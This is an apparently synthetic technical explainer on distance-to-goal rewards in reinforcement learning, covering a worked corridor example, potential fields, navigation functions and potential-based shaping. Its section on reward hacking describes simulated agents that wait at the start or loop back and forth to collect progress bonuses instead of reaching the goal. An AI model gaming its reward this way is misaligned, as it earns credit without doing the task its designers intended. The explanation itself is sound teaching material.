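# Distance-to-goal rewards that lead agents into dead ends, in navigation and robot manipulation

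## Rewarding an agent for getting closer to its goal

In reinforcement learning, a task's designer can add a distance reward, which rewards an agent for being near a goal or moving towards it. Designers use distance rewards to train simulated robots to cross mazes, drones to fly between obstacles and robot arms to push objects into place. Without one, an agent that is rewarded only on arrival may never reach the goal during training. A distance reward takes little computation and works well in open space, but it can lead the agent into a dead end when walls or other obstacles are in the way.

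In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. The terms below follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the field's key concepts.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room to a charging station. The *state* s is a full description of the situation at one moment: the robot's position and heading, and where the furniture stands. An *action* a is what the robot does in one time step, such as turning or driving half a metre forward. The *policy* π is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network that outputs a probability for every action, so the robot may choose different actions in the same state. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot docks or its time runs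 out, and a *rollout* is one run of the policy through a whole episode.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival. That reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. γ also sets how far ahead the agent plans. At γ = 0.99 it plans on the order of 100 steps ahead, and at γ = 0 it maximises only its next reward.

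The *value function* V(s) is the return the robot can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. If the robot is rewarded only for docking, V is close to 1 beside the charger and shrinks with each additional step the robot must take to reach it.

So far the robot has had only one destination. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(a|s, g), also takes the goal g as input, so one network can guide the robot to the charger, the door or any other spot on the floor. The value function becomes V(s, g). In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained such policies on Google Street View images of London, Paris and New York. Their agent travelled through the images to a given destination, then received another.

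### Why an untrained agent learns nothing from a sparse reward

To train the robot, somebody has to write down what counts as success. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, use the standard definition: an episode succeeds once d(s, g) ≤ δ, where d is a distance function and δ a tolerance, perhaps 20 centimetres for the charger. The *sparse reward* is then 1 if the test holds and 0 otherwise. (Some designers pay 0 on success and −1 at every other step.)

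A sparse reward is hard to get wrong because it is simply the task, but it makes the start of training difficult. The network begins with random weights, so the robot moves around near its starting place and run after run returns 0. A learning algorithm improves a policy by making actions more likely when they were followed by more reward than other actions were. If every run has the same return, the algorithm has no basis for favoring any action. A lucky first arrival at the goal gives limited help, because it mostly raises the value of the last few states before the goal. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the remaining problem as one of propagation, in which the signal takes a very long time to travel back from the goal states to the starting states.

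In the city task, Street View panoramas lie about 10 metres apart and destinations can be 5 kilometres away. The agent arrives when it comes within 100 metres of the destination, and an episode lasts 1,000 actions. Even on a straight road and with no mistakes, the agent would need about 490 forward moves to reach the farthest destinations, and each turn also uses an action. Mirowski and colleagues started training with destinations at most 500 metres away, widened the range gradually, and added a small distance reward near the goal.

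Distance is the obvious thing to add to the reward because the designer already has it. The success test computes d(s, g) at every check, but only to see whether it is below δ. As Trott and colleagues point out, the designer can use the same distance to reward the agent without knowing anything more about the task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, also tried rewards for opening doors and picking up objects in small grid worlds, which require the designer to know beforehand that doors and keys matter. With a distance reward, even the first random runs earn different amounts. A robot that drifts from 5 metres away to 4.5 earns more than one that drifts to 5.5.

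The same advice appears well outside robotics. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), written for engineers who control industrial processes, suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with a function of distance, but warns that this may create artificial local optima. A *local optimum* is behaviour that every small change makes worse, though some quite different behaviour would be better.

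### Four ways of paying for distance

Papers use "rewarding distance" to mean several different things. In the table, d(s) is the distance from state s to the goal, and a step takes the robot from s to s′. The table shows the robot's reward for a mid-episode step that starts 5 metres from the charger, with γ = 0.99.

| Payment | Formula | Moves to 4.5 m | Stays at 5 m | Moves to 5.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
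| Distance at every step | −d(s′) | −4.5 | −5 | −5.5 |
| Distance at the end only | −d(s_T) on the last step, 0 before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress reward | d(s) − d(s′) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Potential-based shaping with Φ = −d | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | +0.545 | +0.05 | −0.445 |

The standard distance-to-goal reward is −d at every step, where d is the agent's distance from the goal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), in which φ and ψ can map the state s and the goal g into another space, such as the internal representation of an image network, before the distance is measured. The reward is negative until the agent reaches the goal, so the total depends on the whole route and how long it took. A robot that stays 5 metres from the goal receives −5 at each step.

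Trott and colleagues mostly give the reward at the end of the episode. It is 1 if the run reached the goal and −d(s_T) otherwise, where s_T is the state in which the run stopped. This reward doesn't depend on the route, so a robot that circled the table twice gets the same reward as one that drove straight, provided both stop in the same place.

The *progress reward* is the reduction in distance to the goal over one step. *Think before Go* (2026) uses it for image-goal navigation, in which a robot must find the spot where a photograph was taken. The robot receives this reduction in metres, minus a small constant per step to discourage idling. Within 1 metre of the goal, it is also rewarded for turning towards the photographed view. It receives a bonus of 5 for reaching that 1-metre area and another 5 if its view is within 25 degrees of the right direction.

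Progress payments add up in a simple way, because the intermediate distances cancel:

[d(s₀) − d(s₁)] + [d(s₁) − d(s₂)] + … = d(s₀) − d(s_T)

If a robot is rewarded at each step for how much closer it gets to the goal, one that starts 6 metres away and stops at 2 metres earns a total of 4 by any route, because it regains whatever it loses on a detour when it comes back. A single reward at the end, equal to minus the remaining distance, would give it −2. Without discounting, the two totals differ only by the starting distance, so they rank failed runs from the same starting point identically. The progress reward, however, arrives step by step, close to the actions that produced it.

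*Potential-based shaping* starts from a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. With Φ = −d the payment becomes d(s) − γd(s′), which looks almost like progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, separate the two parts:

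γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [d(s) − d(s′)] + (1 − γ)d(s′)

The term in brackets is the progress reward. The remainder is a small bonus that grows with the robot's distance from the goal. The robot receives it even when standing still, which is why the table shows +0.05 for staying put. (Khabibullaev and Dandekar also divide d by its value at the start, so every episode begins with Φ = −1.) If γ = 1, the bonus vanishes and potential-based shaping equals the progress reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use this form.

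Designers also combine these rewards and attach conditions to them. In the city task, Mirowski and colleagues give early rewards only within 200 metres of the destination. The amount rises from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100. The agent can collect it only once per panorama and only while getting closer, because otherwise it might learn to wander near the destination collecting early rewards.

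### Straight-line, geodesic and temporal distance

None of the four formulas specifies how to measure the distance d. *Straight-line distance*, or Euclidean distance, ignores obstacles. *Geodesic distance* is the length of the shortest obstacle-free path. *Temporal distance* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. In manipulation tasks, d is often the distance from the object to its target position, which can be measured in the same three ways.

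Suppose a robot is 6 metres from its charger, and a thin partition halfway between them ends 4 metres to one side. The robot must drive 5 metres to that end and 5 more to the charger, so the geodesic distance is 10 metres, while the straight-line distance is 6. If the robot covers half a metre per step and spends four steps turning, the temporal distance is 24 steps. If it instead drives straight ahead until it touches the partition, the straight-line distance falls from 6 metres to 3, but the geodesic distance falls only from 10 metres to 9.

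Temporal and geodesic distance can differ even when no wall is in the way. In MiniGrid, the family of grid-world tasks that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used for their experiments, the agent can step only in the direction it faces. The cell directly behind it is one cell away in both Euclidean and geodesic distance, but reaching it takes three actions, two turns and a step. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) note in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* that temporal distance can also depend on direction. A robot may roll down a ramp in far fewer steps than it needs to climb back, although the path is equally long both ways.

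In an empty room, the choice between straight-line and geodesic distance hardly matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar observe that early experiments on potential-based shaping used grids without walls, where the number of rows and columns to the goal equals the length of the shortest path. In a maze, the two distances can differ greatly. Klein and colleagues compared them in a U-shaped corridor for a simulated four-legged robot and found that they nearly agree over short stretches but diverge as the route gets longer. They then picked pairs of goals at about the same straight-line distance whose routes differed in length by at least 10 simulator units. Ranking each pair by straight-line distance correctly identified the goal with the longer route about half the time, no better than chance.

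These distances also require different information. Straight-line distance requires two sets of coordinates, while geodesic distance requires a map of the obstacles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar run a breadth-first search on this map, counting moves outward cell by cell. Temporal distance depends on how the robot moves as well as on the map, and researchers usually estimate it from experience. Yu and colleagues describe methods that train a network to predict the number of steps between a state and a goal.

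A goal-conditioned value function already estimates how many steps remain to the goal, as *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes. If the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until arrival, with no discounting, the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. If it instead receives a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a value of 0.86 corresponds to about 15 steps.

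### What learning algorithms do with the reward

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run it, estimate how much better each action turned out than the policy's average from that state (the *advantage*), and make the better actions more probable. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, as a way to avoid large policy updates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar argue that because PPO learns from single-step rewards and short sums of them, two reward functions that give the same total over an episode can still train it differently.

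Value-based methods such as DQN (Deep Q-Network) learn Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They move each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q, so a distance reward affects its behaviour only through these estimates.

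### Five views and three disputed questions

Researchers disagree about what to do when obstacles make the straight-line distance misleading. Some keep that distance but change how they reward it, and potential-based shaping is the best-known proposal of this kind. Trott and colleagues also keep it, but they run the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal and reward each run for ending away from where the other ended. A third approach is to measure distance along the free path, which requires a map or a substitute for one. A fourth is to have the agent learn the distance from its own experience. A fifth is to drop the distance reward and have the agent learn from the sparse reward by other means, such as *hindsight relabelling*, which treats the state a failed run reached as if it had been the goal.

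These views differ on three questions. The first is whether agents get stuck because of the straight-line distance itself or because of how designers turn it into a reward. The second is what experiments show about the proposed remedies in AntMaze, a family of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through U-shaped and multi-room mazes. The third is whether robot arms get stuck in the same way, where the equivalent of standing against a wall would be pressing on the wrong side of an object.

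## How a wall turns the distance reward into a trap

A small grid shows how the trap forms. It has seven columns, x = 0 to 6, and three rows, y = 0 to 2. An agent starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (0, 2), two squares above. A wall fills the middle row except for one opening at x = 6. Each move takes the agent one square up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was.

Without the wall, the agent could finish the task in two moves up, each of which would reduce the distance. The wall makes the shortest route 14 moves: six right, two up through the opening, and six back to the left.

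| Moves made | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Straight-line distance | 2 | 2.83 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves left | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Along the path around the wall, the straight-line distance to the goal rises from 2 to 6.32 and first falls below 2 at move 13. Of the 13 squares on the path between start and goal, 11 are farther from the goal than the start is. No square on the agent's side of the wall is closer to the goal than the start.

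The agent's behavior then depends on how the designer bases the reward on distance. Under some designs, the agent can collect more reward by waiting at the start than by reaching the goal. Under others, reaching the goal would bring more reward, but the agent can still learn to stop at the wall. If the designer rewards approach without penalizing retreat, the agent can collect the most reward by moving back and forth.

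### Waiting earns more than arriving

Suppose the agent receives −d after every move, and the episode ends on arrival or after T moves. The walk to the goal then costs

2.24 + 2.83 + 3.61 + 4.47 + 5.39 + 6.32 + 6.08 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 ≈ 51.9

An agent that stays at (0, 0) receives a penalty of 2 per move, or 2T in total. With a limit of 20 moves, the total penalty is 40 for staying and 51.9 for walking to the goal, so the best policy is to push against the wall for the whole episode, even though there is ample time to reach the goal. Staying remains optimal up to T = 25. At T = 26 its penalty is 52, so walking to the goal is better by 0.1.

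A bonus of 1 for arriving doesn't change that limit. A bonus of 25 would make arriving the better choice whenever the agent has time to get there, but the designer would have to know the route to know that 25 is enough. Longer episodes don't always help either. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total penalty for waiting forever is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while the penalty for the walk is about 30.

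A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Trott and colleagues objected that if an agent starts close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, the small penalties for staying there the whole episode can add up to less than the large penalties for going around. The reviewer suggested rewarding the change in distance instead. With this reward and no discounting, the agent in the corridor gets a total of 0 for waiting and 2 for reaching the goal, whatever the time limit.

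The objection holds if the agent receives the reward at every step. The published paper instead defines the reward by the state in which a run ends, so the agent gets the highest reward only by ending at the goal.

### Arriving earns most, but learning settles at the wall

Suppose the agent instead receives a reward only at the end of the episode, 1 if it has reached the goal and −d otherwise. A run that ends at the start gets −2, and a successful run gets 1. With a time limit of 14 moves or more, the best policy under this reward reaches the goal, but a learning algorithm may never find it.

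The algorithm learns from the runs it has collected, and most early attempts to go round the wall fail. Suppose the agent earns −2 by staying near the start. If it sets out for the opening, it earns 1 when it succeeds, and when it fails it ends up 4 units from the goal on average, for −4. If a share q of its attempts succeed, setting out earns q − 4(1 − q) on average. This exceeds −2 only when q is above 0.4, so below that success rate the rewards favour staying.

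An untrained agent falls far short of that rate. If it chooses each of the four moves with equal probability, it takes the direct 13-move path to (1, 2), the first square closer to the goal than the start, with probability 4⁻¹³, or about 1 in 67 million. When paths with detours are included, the agent reaches the goal within 25 moves in roughly 1 episode in 14,000. With no time limit, it would need 420 moves on average.

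In a corridor this small, an agent that kept moving at random would reach the goal fairly often if its episodes were long enough. Training instead makes moves to the left more likely, because the early runs that happen to end near x = 0 earn the most. At first the agent needs 84 moves on average to reach the square below the opening. If training raises its probability of moving left in the bottom row from 25% to 40% and lowers its probability of moving right from 25% to 10%, that average rises to about 18,000.

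The distance reward has then made the goal harder to discover than it was before training. Once nearly every run ends at the start and earns −2, the agent is in the same position as an untrained agent with a sparse reward, except that it explores less.

### Stable local optima and basins of attraction

Trott and colleagues describe this process in terms of the distribution of *terminal states*, the states where the policy's runs end. Training changes the policy and therefore where its runs end, which changes the rewards for the next round of training. They call a local optimum *stable* if it is surrounded by a set of policies, its *basin of attraction*, from which continued training always makes the terminal states converge on that optimum.

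A basin of attraction is a set of policies, so two agents on the same square may be in different basins. In the corridor, a policy that usually moves left along the bottom row is in the basin of the wall. A policy that already reaches the goal in most runs is in the basin of the goal, and further training with the same reward would improve it. The outcome of training therefore depends heavily on the starting policy, and random initial weights tend to be a bad start when the route first leads away from the goal.

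Trott and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a circular track, warped so that one part is close to the goal in straight-line distance but doesn't lead directly to it. The agent observes its two-dimensional position, moves along the track for five steps, and receives a reward based on where it stops. From its starting position, moving closer to the goal leads it to that part of the track. Over training, its stopping points concentrate there.

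They then repeated the training with another reward for stopping far from that point, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The track and starting position were the same, so the agent had already been capable of solving the task. However, the experimenters had to know where the trap was to add this reward. Their method estimates its location by pairing runs.

The same failure occurred in a larger test, a 10 × 10 maze. The agent received its own coordinates and the goal's, but no information about the walls, and had 50 steps to reach the goal. Trained with PPO and given the distance reward at the end of each episode, it never reached the goal in any of five training runs. Each time, it learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze that is close to the goal but doesn't lead to it.

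The strength of the trap depends on the shape of the route. Trott and colleagues also built U-shaped hallways with sides of different lengths. In the longest hallway, nearly every point was farther from the goal in a straight line than the point where agents get stuck. In the corridor, moving the opening from x = 6 to x = 10 would raise the greatest straight-line distance to the goal along the route from 6.32 to 10.2.

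An agent can learn to settle in the wrong place even when the task requires no detour. In another of their tasks, the agent moves over a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all switched off at first, and has to reproduce a given picture by switching pixels on. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. Every correct switch reduces the distance by one, so the agent can reach the goal without ever increasing it.

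An untrained agent switches pixels almost at random. If the picture has 20 of its 169 pixels on, the agent's first switch is wrong 88% of the time. Trott and colleagues trained agents with PPO on this distance, and the agents soon learned never to switch any pixels. They would have earned more with a small change in behaviour, switching only correct pixels, so the failure came from what they tried early in training. The same problem arises with robot arms, where an object can get stuck without a wall.

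### Moving back and forth earns most

In the third case, the designer rewards the agent for every reduction in distance to the goal and applies no penalty when the distance grows. The aim is to encourage progress without punishing detours, which seems sensible in a maze.

In the corridor, the agent earns nothing by stepping right from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and 0.24 by stepping back. In an episode of 100 moves, 50 of these round trips earn 11.8. The direct walk to the goal earns nothing for the first six moves, 6.32 for the rest, and 1 for arriving, a total of 7.32. Moving back and forth between (5, 0) and (6, 0) earns even more, at 0.94 per round trip. If arrival ends the episode, an agent that kept track of time would earn the most by delaying its arrival until its last move.

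Ng, Harada and Russell described this problem in 1999 with the example of an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and could collect a bonus for progress by riding in circles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of this kind on two 9 × 9 MiniGrid tasks. A wall with a single opening separated the agent from the goal in one task, and a line of lava separated them in the other. They trained ten agents on each task with PPO, and none of the 20 learned to reach the goal.

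When the trained agents always took their most probable action, almost every episode contained a loop. Episodes that ran out of time collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, while the task reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. When the same straight-line distance was used for potential-based shaping, such episodes collected between 2.05 and 2.50, because moving away then cancels most of what the agent earned by approaching. The lack of a penalty for moving away is therefore the likely cause of the loops, though the evidence comes from two small tasks and one set of PPO settings.

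Agents also find this behaviour easily, because a step away and back is likely to occur in the first few random moves of training, while going round the wall takes a long sequence of moves that bring no reward.

### Reward hacking or a failure of learning

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward under the designer's formula without doing what the designer wanted. Waiting at the start when T is 25 or less is reward hacking, and so is moving back and forth for an uncharged bonus. Both behaviours earn more than going straight to the goal, so a better learning algorithm would find them sooner, and more training would make the agent repeat them more consistently.

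If an agent settles at the wall when the reward is given at the end of an episode, learning has failed. The reward ranks behaviours correctly, so a perfect learner would reach the goal. More exploration, a better starting policy, or starting positions closer to the goal can help.

Changing the time limit by one step can turn one problem into the other. If the agent receives −d at every step, waiting is the best policy at T = 25 and the second-best at T = 26. An agent trained with either limit would probably end up pushing against the wall, so an observer could not tell from its behavior which problem it had.

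To check whether the reward or the learning is at fault, the designer can guide the agent through a successful run by hand and add up its reward, discounted as in training. If the stuck agent earns more than that, the designer has to change the reward. If it earns less, the reward may be fine and the problem may lie in the learning. The check requires knowing a route to the goal, which is easy in a test maze but may be hard in a real building.

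Rewarding changes in distance, as the reviewer suggested, makes reaching the goal the best policy in the corridor, but learning can still settle at the wall. Under this reward, the agent loses 0.24 on its first move to the right and a total of 4.32 by the time it stands below the opening. It recovers this only after it has gone through.

### The same trap in robotics before reinforcement learning

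Robotics engineers had met this trap decades earlier, in robots that followed a fixed rule rather than learning. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) proposed steering a robot with an *artificial potential field*. The controller adds up imaginary forces that pull the robot toward the goal and push it away from every nearby obstacle, then moves the robot in the direction of their sum.

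In the simplest version, the attraction is −k(x − x_g), where x is the robot's position, x_g the goal and k a constant, so it acts like a spring stretched between the robot and the goal. The repulsion grows without limit as the robot approaches an obstacle's surface and is zero beyond a set distance. Both forces are slopes of a potential, which can be pictured as a landscape with the goal at the bottom of a valley and obstacles as steep hills.

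The method was attractive because it was fast. At the time, robots usually avoided obstacles with a separate path planner, which was often several orders of magnitude slower than the robot's responses. Khatib put obstacle avoidance into the control loop, which ran 225 times a second on a PUMA 560 robot arm, and demonstrated it with moving obstacles.

In the corridor, the attraction pulls such a robot up towards (0, 2) until the wall's repulsion cancels it and the robot stops. If somebody pushes the robot slightly to the right, the attraction points up and to the left and pulls it back. Khatib acknowledged that in cluttered surroundings the potential can have local minima where the robot comes to rest before reaching its goal. He attributed this to the method's local view of the environment and suggested that a planner supply intermediate goals.

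Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, called such traps perhaps the best-known problem with potential field methods. Their example is a robot that runs into a dead end, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. They first used rules of thumb to get their robot out, but these tended to produce roundabout paths. They then added a planner that computed a new path whenever the controller detected a trap.

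Their evidence for traps comes from earlier work. The experiments they report, with a 125 kg robot called CARMEL, mostly concern oscillation near walls and in narrow passages. They eventually abandoned potential fields.

They also describe how, at a doorway, the repulsions from the two door posts can add up to a force pointing away from the opening, so the robot turns back from a gap it could pass through. In the corridor, this could keep the robot from using the opening at x = 6 even if it got there. Distance rewards usually don't have this problem, since a plain distance reward has no repulsive part and the wall only stops the agent.

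The other difference is that a robot in a potential field follows the slope downhill from the first second and gets stuck in its first run, while a learning agent's policy follows the rewards gradually, over many runs. The agent begins with random moves, so it may pass through the opening by luck and discover the route before its policy settles.

### Navigation functions

A potential field without false minima would remove the trap, and in the late 1980s researchers worked out how to build one. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, considered a robot small enough to treat as a point, in a round room with round obstacles that don't touch one another or the room's edge. They defined a *navigation function*, a smooth potential φ that ranges from 0 to 1, has its only minimum at the goal, and equals 1 on every obstacle and on the room's boundary. (It also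 has to meet a technical condition that rules out flat stretches.) Their construction comes to

φ(q) = D / (Dᵏ + β)^(1/k)

Here q is the robot's position and D is its squared straight-line distance to the goal. The product β has one factor for each obstacle and one for the boundary, and each factor is zero on its own surface and positive in free space. At the goal, D = 0, so φ = 0, and on any surface, β = 0, so φ = 1.

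The whole number k sets how much weight the goal gets relative to the obstacles. When k is large, the distance term dominates away from the obstacles, so the potential slopes down towards the goal there. Any point other than the goal where the slope is zero must then lie close to an obstacle. Rimon and Koditschek proved that for large enough k, the potential at each of these points still falls in a direction along the obstacle's surface, so none of them is a minimum and the robot slides round the obstacle.

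These points can't be removed completely. If a round obstacle stands exactly between the robot and its goal, there is a line behind the obstacle where going left and going right are equally good, and a smooth field has to be zero somewhere on that line. Filippidis and Kyriakopoulos describe the remaining points as unstable, meaning that only a set of starting positions with zero area leads to them, and in practice any small disturbance gets the robot moving again. The robot is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal from almost every starting position, and no smooth field can do better.

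Round obstacles can't form a dead end. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) extends the method to obstacles made of overlapping pieces, such as a U made of three bars. It transforms the complicated map into one with round obstacles, where a navigation function is already known, and carries that function back to the original map.

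In *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions*, Rimon and Koditschek (1992) stated that a navigation function exists for any robot and any obstacle course, but they gave formulas only for particular classes. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* instead uses functions whose value at each point is the average of the values around it. Such a function can't have a minimum in free space, because some neighbouring value is always as low or lower.

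All of these constructions require knowing where the obstacles are. The round-room version requires the exact centre and radius of every obstacle, and the version for complicated shapes requires a formula for each piece and a record of how the pieces overlap. Rimon and Koditschek called perfect advance knowledge "obviously unrealistic" and left relaxing that assumption to later work. Their 1990 method also requires much more computation for robots with many joints, since in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the robot can move.

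In the corridor, the number of moves left serves the same purpose as a navigation function, because it falls by one with every correct move and has its only minimum at the goal. But like a navigation function, it requires a map of the walls.

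## First view: keep the distance and change how it is paid

In the corridor, changing the formula that turns distance into reward changed the best behaviour, even though the distance measure stayed the same. On the first view, designers can therefore keep the straight-line distance and fix the formula.

Another argument for this view, from Khabibullaev and Dandekar, is that most of the studies that found the straight-line distance worse than an obstacle-aware one did not use potential-based shaping. Trott and colleagues, for instance, mostly gave the distance reward at the end of the episode, so it is hard to tell whether their agents failed because of the distance measure or because of how the reward was given.

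### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that adding the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does not change a task's optimal policies, for any function Φ of the state. When γ = 1, the proof also requires that the task eventually ends under every policy.

The reason is that the potentials cancel along the way, as the distances do in the progress reward. With discounting, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Over T steps, the shaping rewards therefore add up to

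γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the remaining term, −Φ(s₀), changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect their ranking. A policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is therefore also nearly optimal in the original one.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other formula provides this guarantee unless the designer assumes something further about the task. In a simplified version of their bicycle problem, the rider receives −1 for each step and 100 on arrival. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back give a total reward of 1, and the rider can keep collecting it by repeating the two steps forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each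 step toward the goal, the step back also subtracts 3, so the total is −2, as it was before the designer added anything.

### Episodes that stop

Most training episodes do end, and then the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. The agent's actions influence where the episode ends, so this term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a start with a potential of 0, entering the first state gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state, which has no reward of its own, whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

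Grześ fixes this by setting Φ to zero in the state where a run ends, even if it ends because time is up. The same state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it. The discounted shaping rewards then add up to exactly −Φ(s₀) for every run that starts in s₀.

In the corridor with γ = 1 and Φ = −d, that sum is 2. An agent that waits at the start receives nothing until its last move, which gives a reward of 2 because the potential rises from −2 to 0. An agent that stops 4 units from the goal loses 2 on the way and gains 4 on its last move, so its total is also 2. Success and failure differ only by the reward of 1 for arriving, so attempting the route is worthwhile at any success rate above zero. When the designer used −d as the reward at the end of the episode, attempting the route was worthwhile only if the agent succeeded more than 40% of the time.

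Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in lava, but not at the time limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, discounting multiplies the leftover term by about 0.04, so the guarantee still holds approximately. In a short episode without discounting, failing to set the potential to zero at the time limit would bring back the 40% threshold.

### Why the optimal value function is the ideal potential

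Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every state s, under any policy. If the designer sets Φ to V*, the value function of the best policy, the best achievable value in the shaped task is zero everywhere. The agent no longer has to work out the long-term consequences of an action, because the immediate reward already accounts for them.

Suppose each move in the corridor gives a reward of −1, γ = 1, and the potential is V*. V* is minus the number of moves left, so it starts at −14. Stepping right gives −1 and raises the potential by 1, for a total of 0. Pushing against the wall totals −1, and stepping back totals −2. An agent that maximized only its next reward would therefore take the direct route around the wall.

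A designer who knew V* would not need to train the agent, so Ng and colleagues suggest approximating V*. They tested this on an open grid where the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of rows plus columns to the goal, divided by 0.8.

In the corridor, the straight-line distance is a poor estimate of V*. Along the bottom row, it even ranks the squares in the opposite order to V*, since Φ is highest at x = 0, where V* is lowest.

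| Move along the route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward, Φ = −straight-line distance | −0.24 | −0.59 | −0.78 | −0.87 | −0.91 | −0.94 | +0.24 | +0.08 | +1 each |
| Shaping reward, Φ = −moves left | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 each |

With the straight-line potential, the last eight moves give a total reward of +6.32, but the agent does not recover its early losses of 4.32 until move 12. Although the potential does not change which policy is best, an agent that has never gone through the opening has experienced only the losses.

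Ng and colleagues also built potentials from subgoals. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. A designer who knew about the opening at x = 6 could treat it as a flag, which would remove the losses on the way there. But the designer would need part of a map to know where to put the flag.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

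Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does to a learner that keeps a table of Q-values. He compares two learners. Learner A starts with every estimate at zero and receives shaping rewards. Learner B receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). After each step, both correct their estimates in proportion to an error:

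A: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

B: r + γ max Q_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)

At the start, Q_B = Q_A + Φ. Substituting this into B's error gives A's error, so both tables change by the same amount and the relation still holds after the update. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action looks best. Given the same experience, the two learners choose their next actions with the same probabilities. This holds for learners that always take the best-looking action and those that sometimes explore at random.

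A potential is therefore a set of initial value estimates, and learning speed depends on their quality. Wiewiora warns that if the estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, it grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something else when an overestimated action returns less than expected. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding by Dann and colleagues that, for learners that explore at random with a fixed probability, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

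In the corridor, the effect of Φ = −d depends on whether moves carry a penalty. If the penalty is 1 per move, the true value of the start is −14 and the agent's initial estimate is −2. The straight-line distance never exceeds the number of moves left, so the initial estimates are never too low. The penalty for each push against the wall lowers the agent's estimates there, until stepping right has a higher estimate.

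If the agent instead receives only a reward of 1 on arrival, the true values are positive and the guesses, from −2 down to −6.32, are too low. With γ = 1, pushing against the wall leaves the estimate for that action at −2, while stepping right lowers its estimate towards −2.24. The agent stays at the wall except when it explores at random. The distance and the shaping formula are the same in both cases, so whether the agent escapes depends only on the penalty per move.

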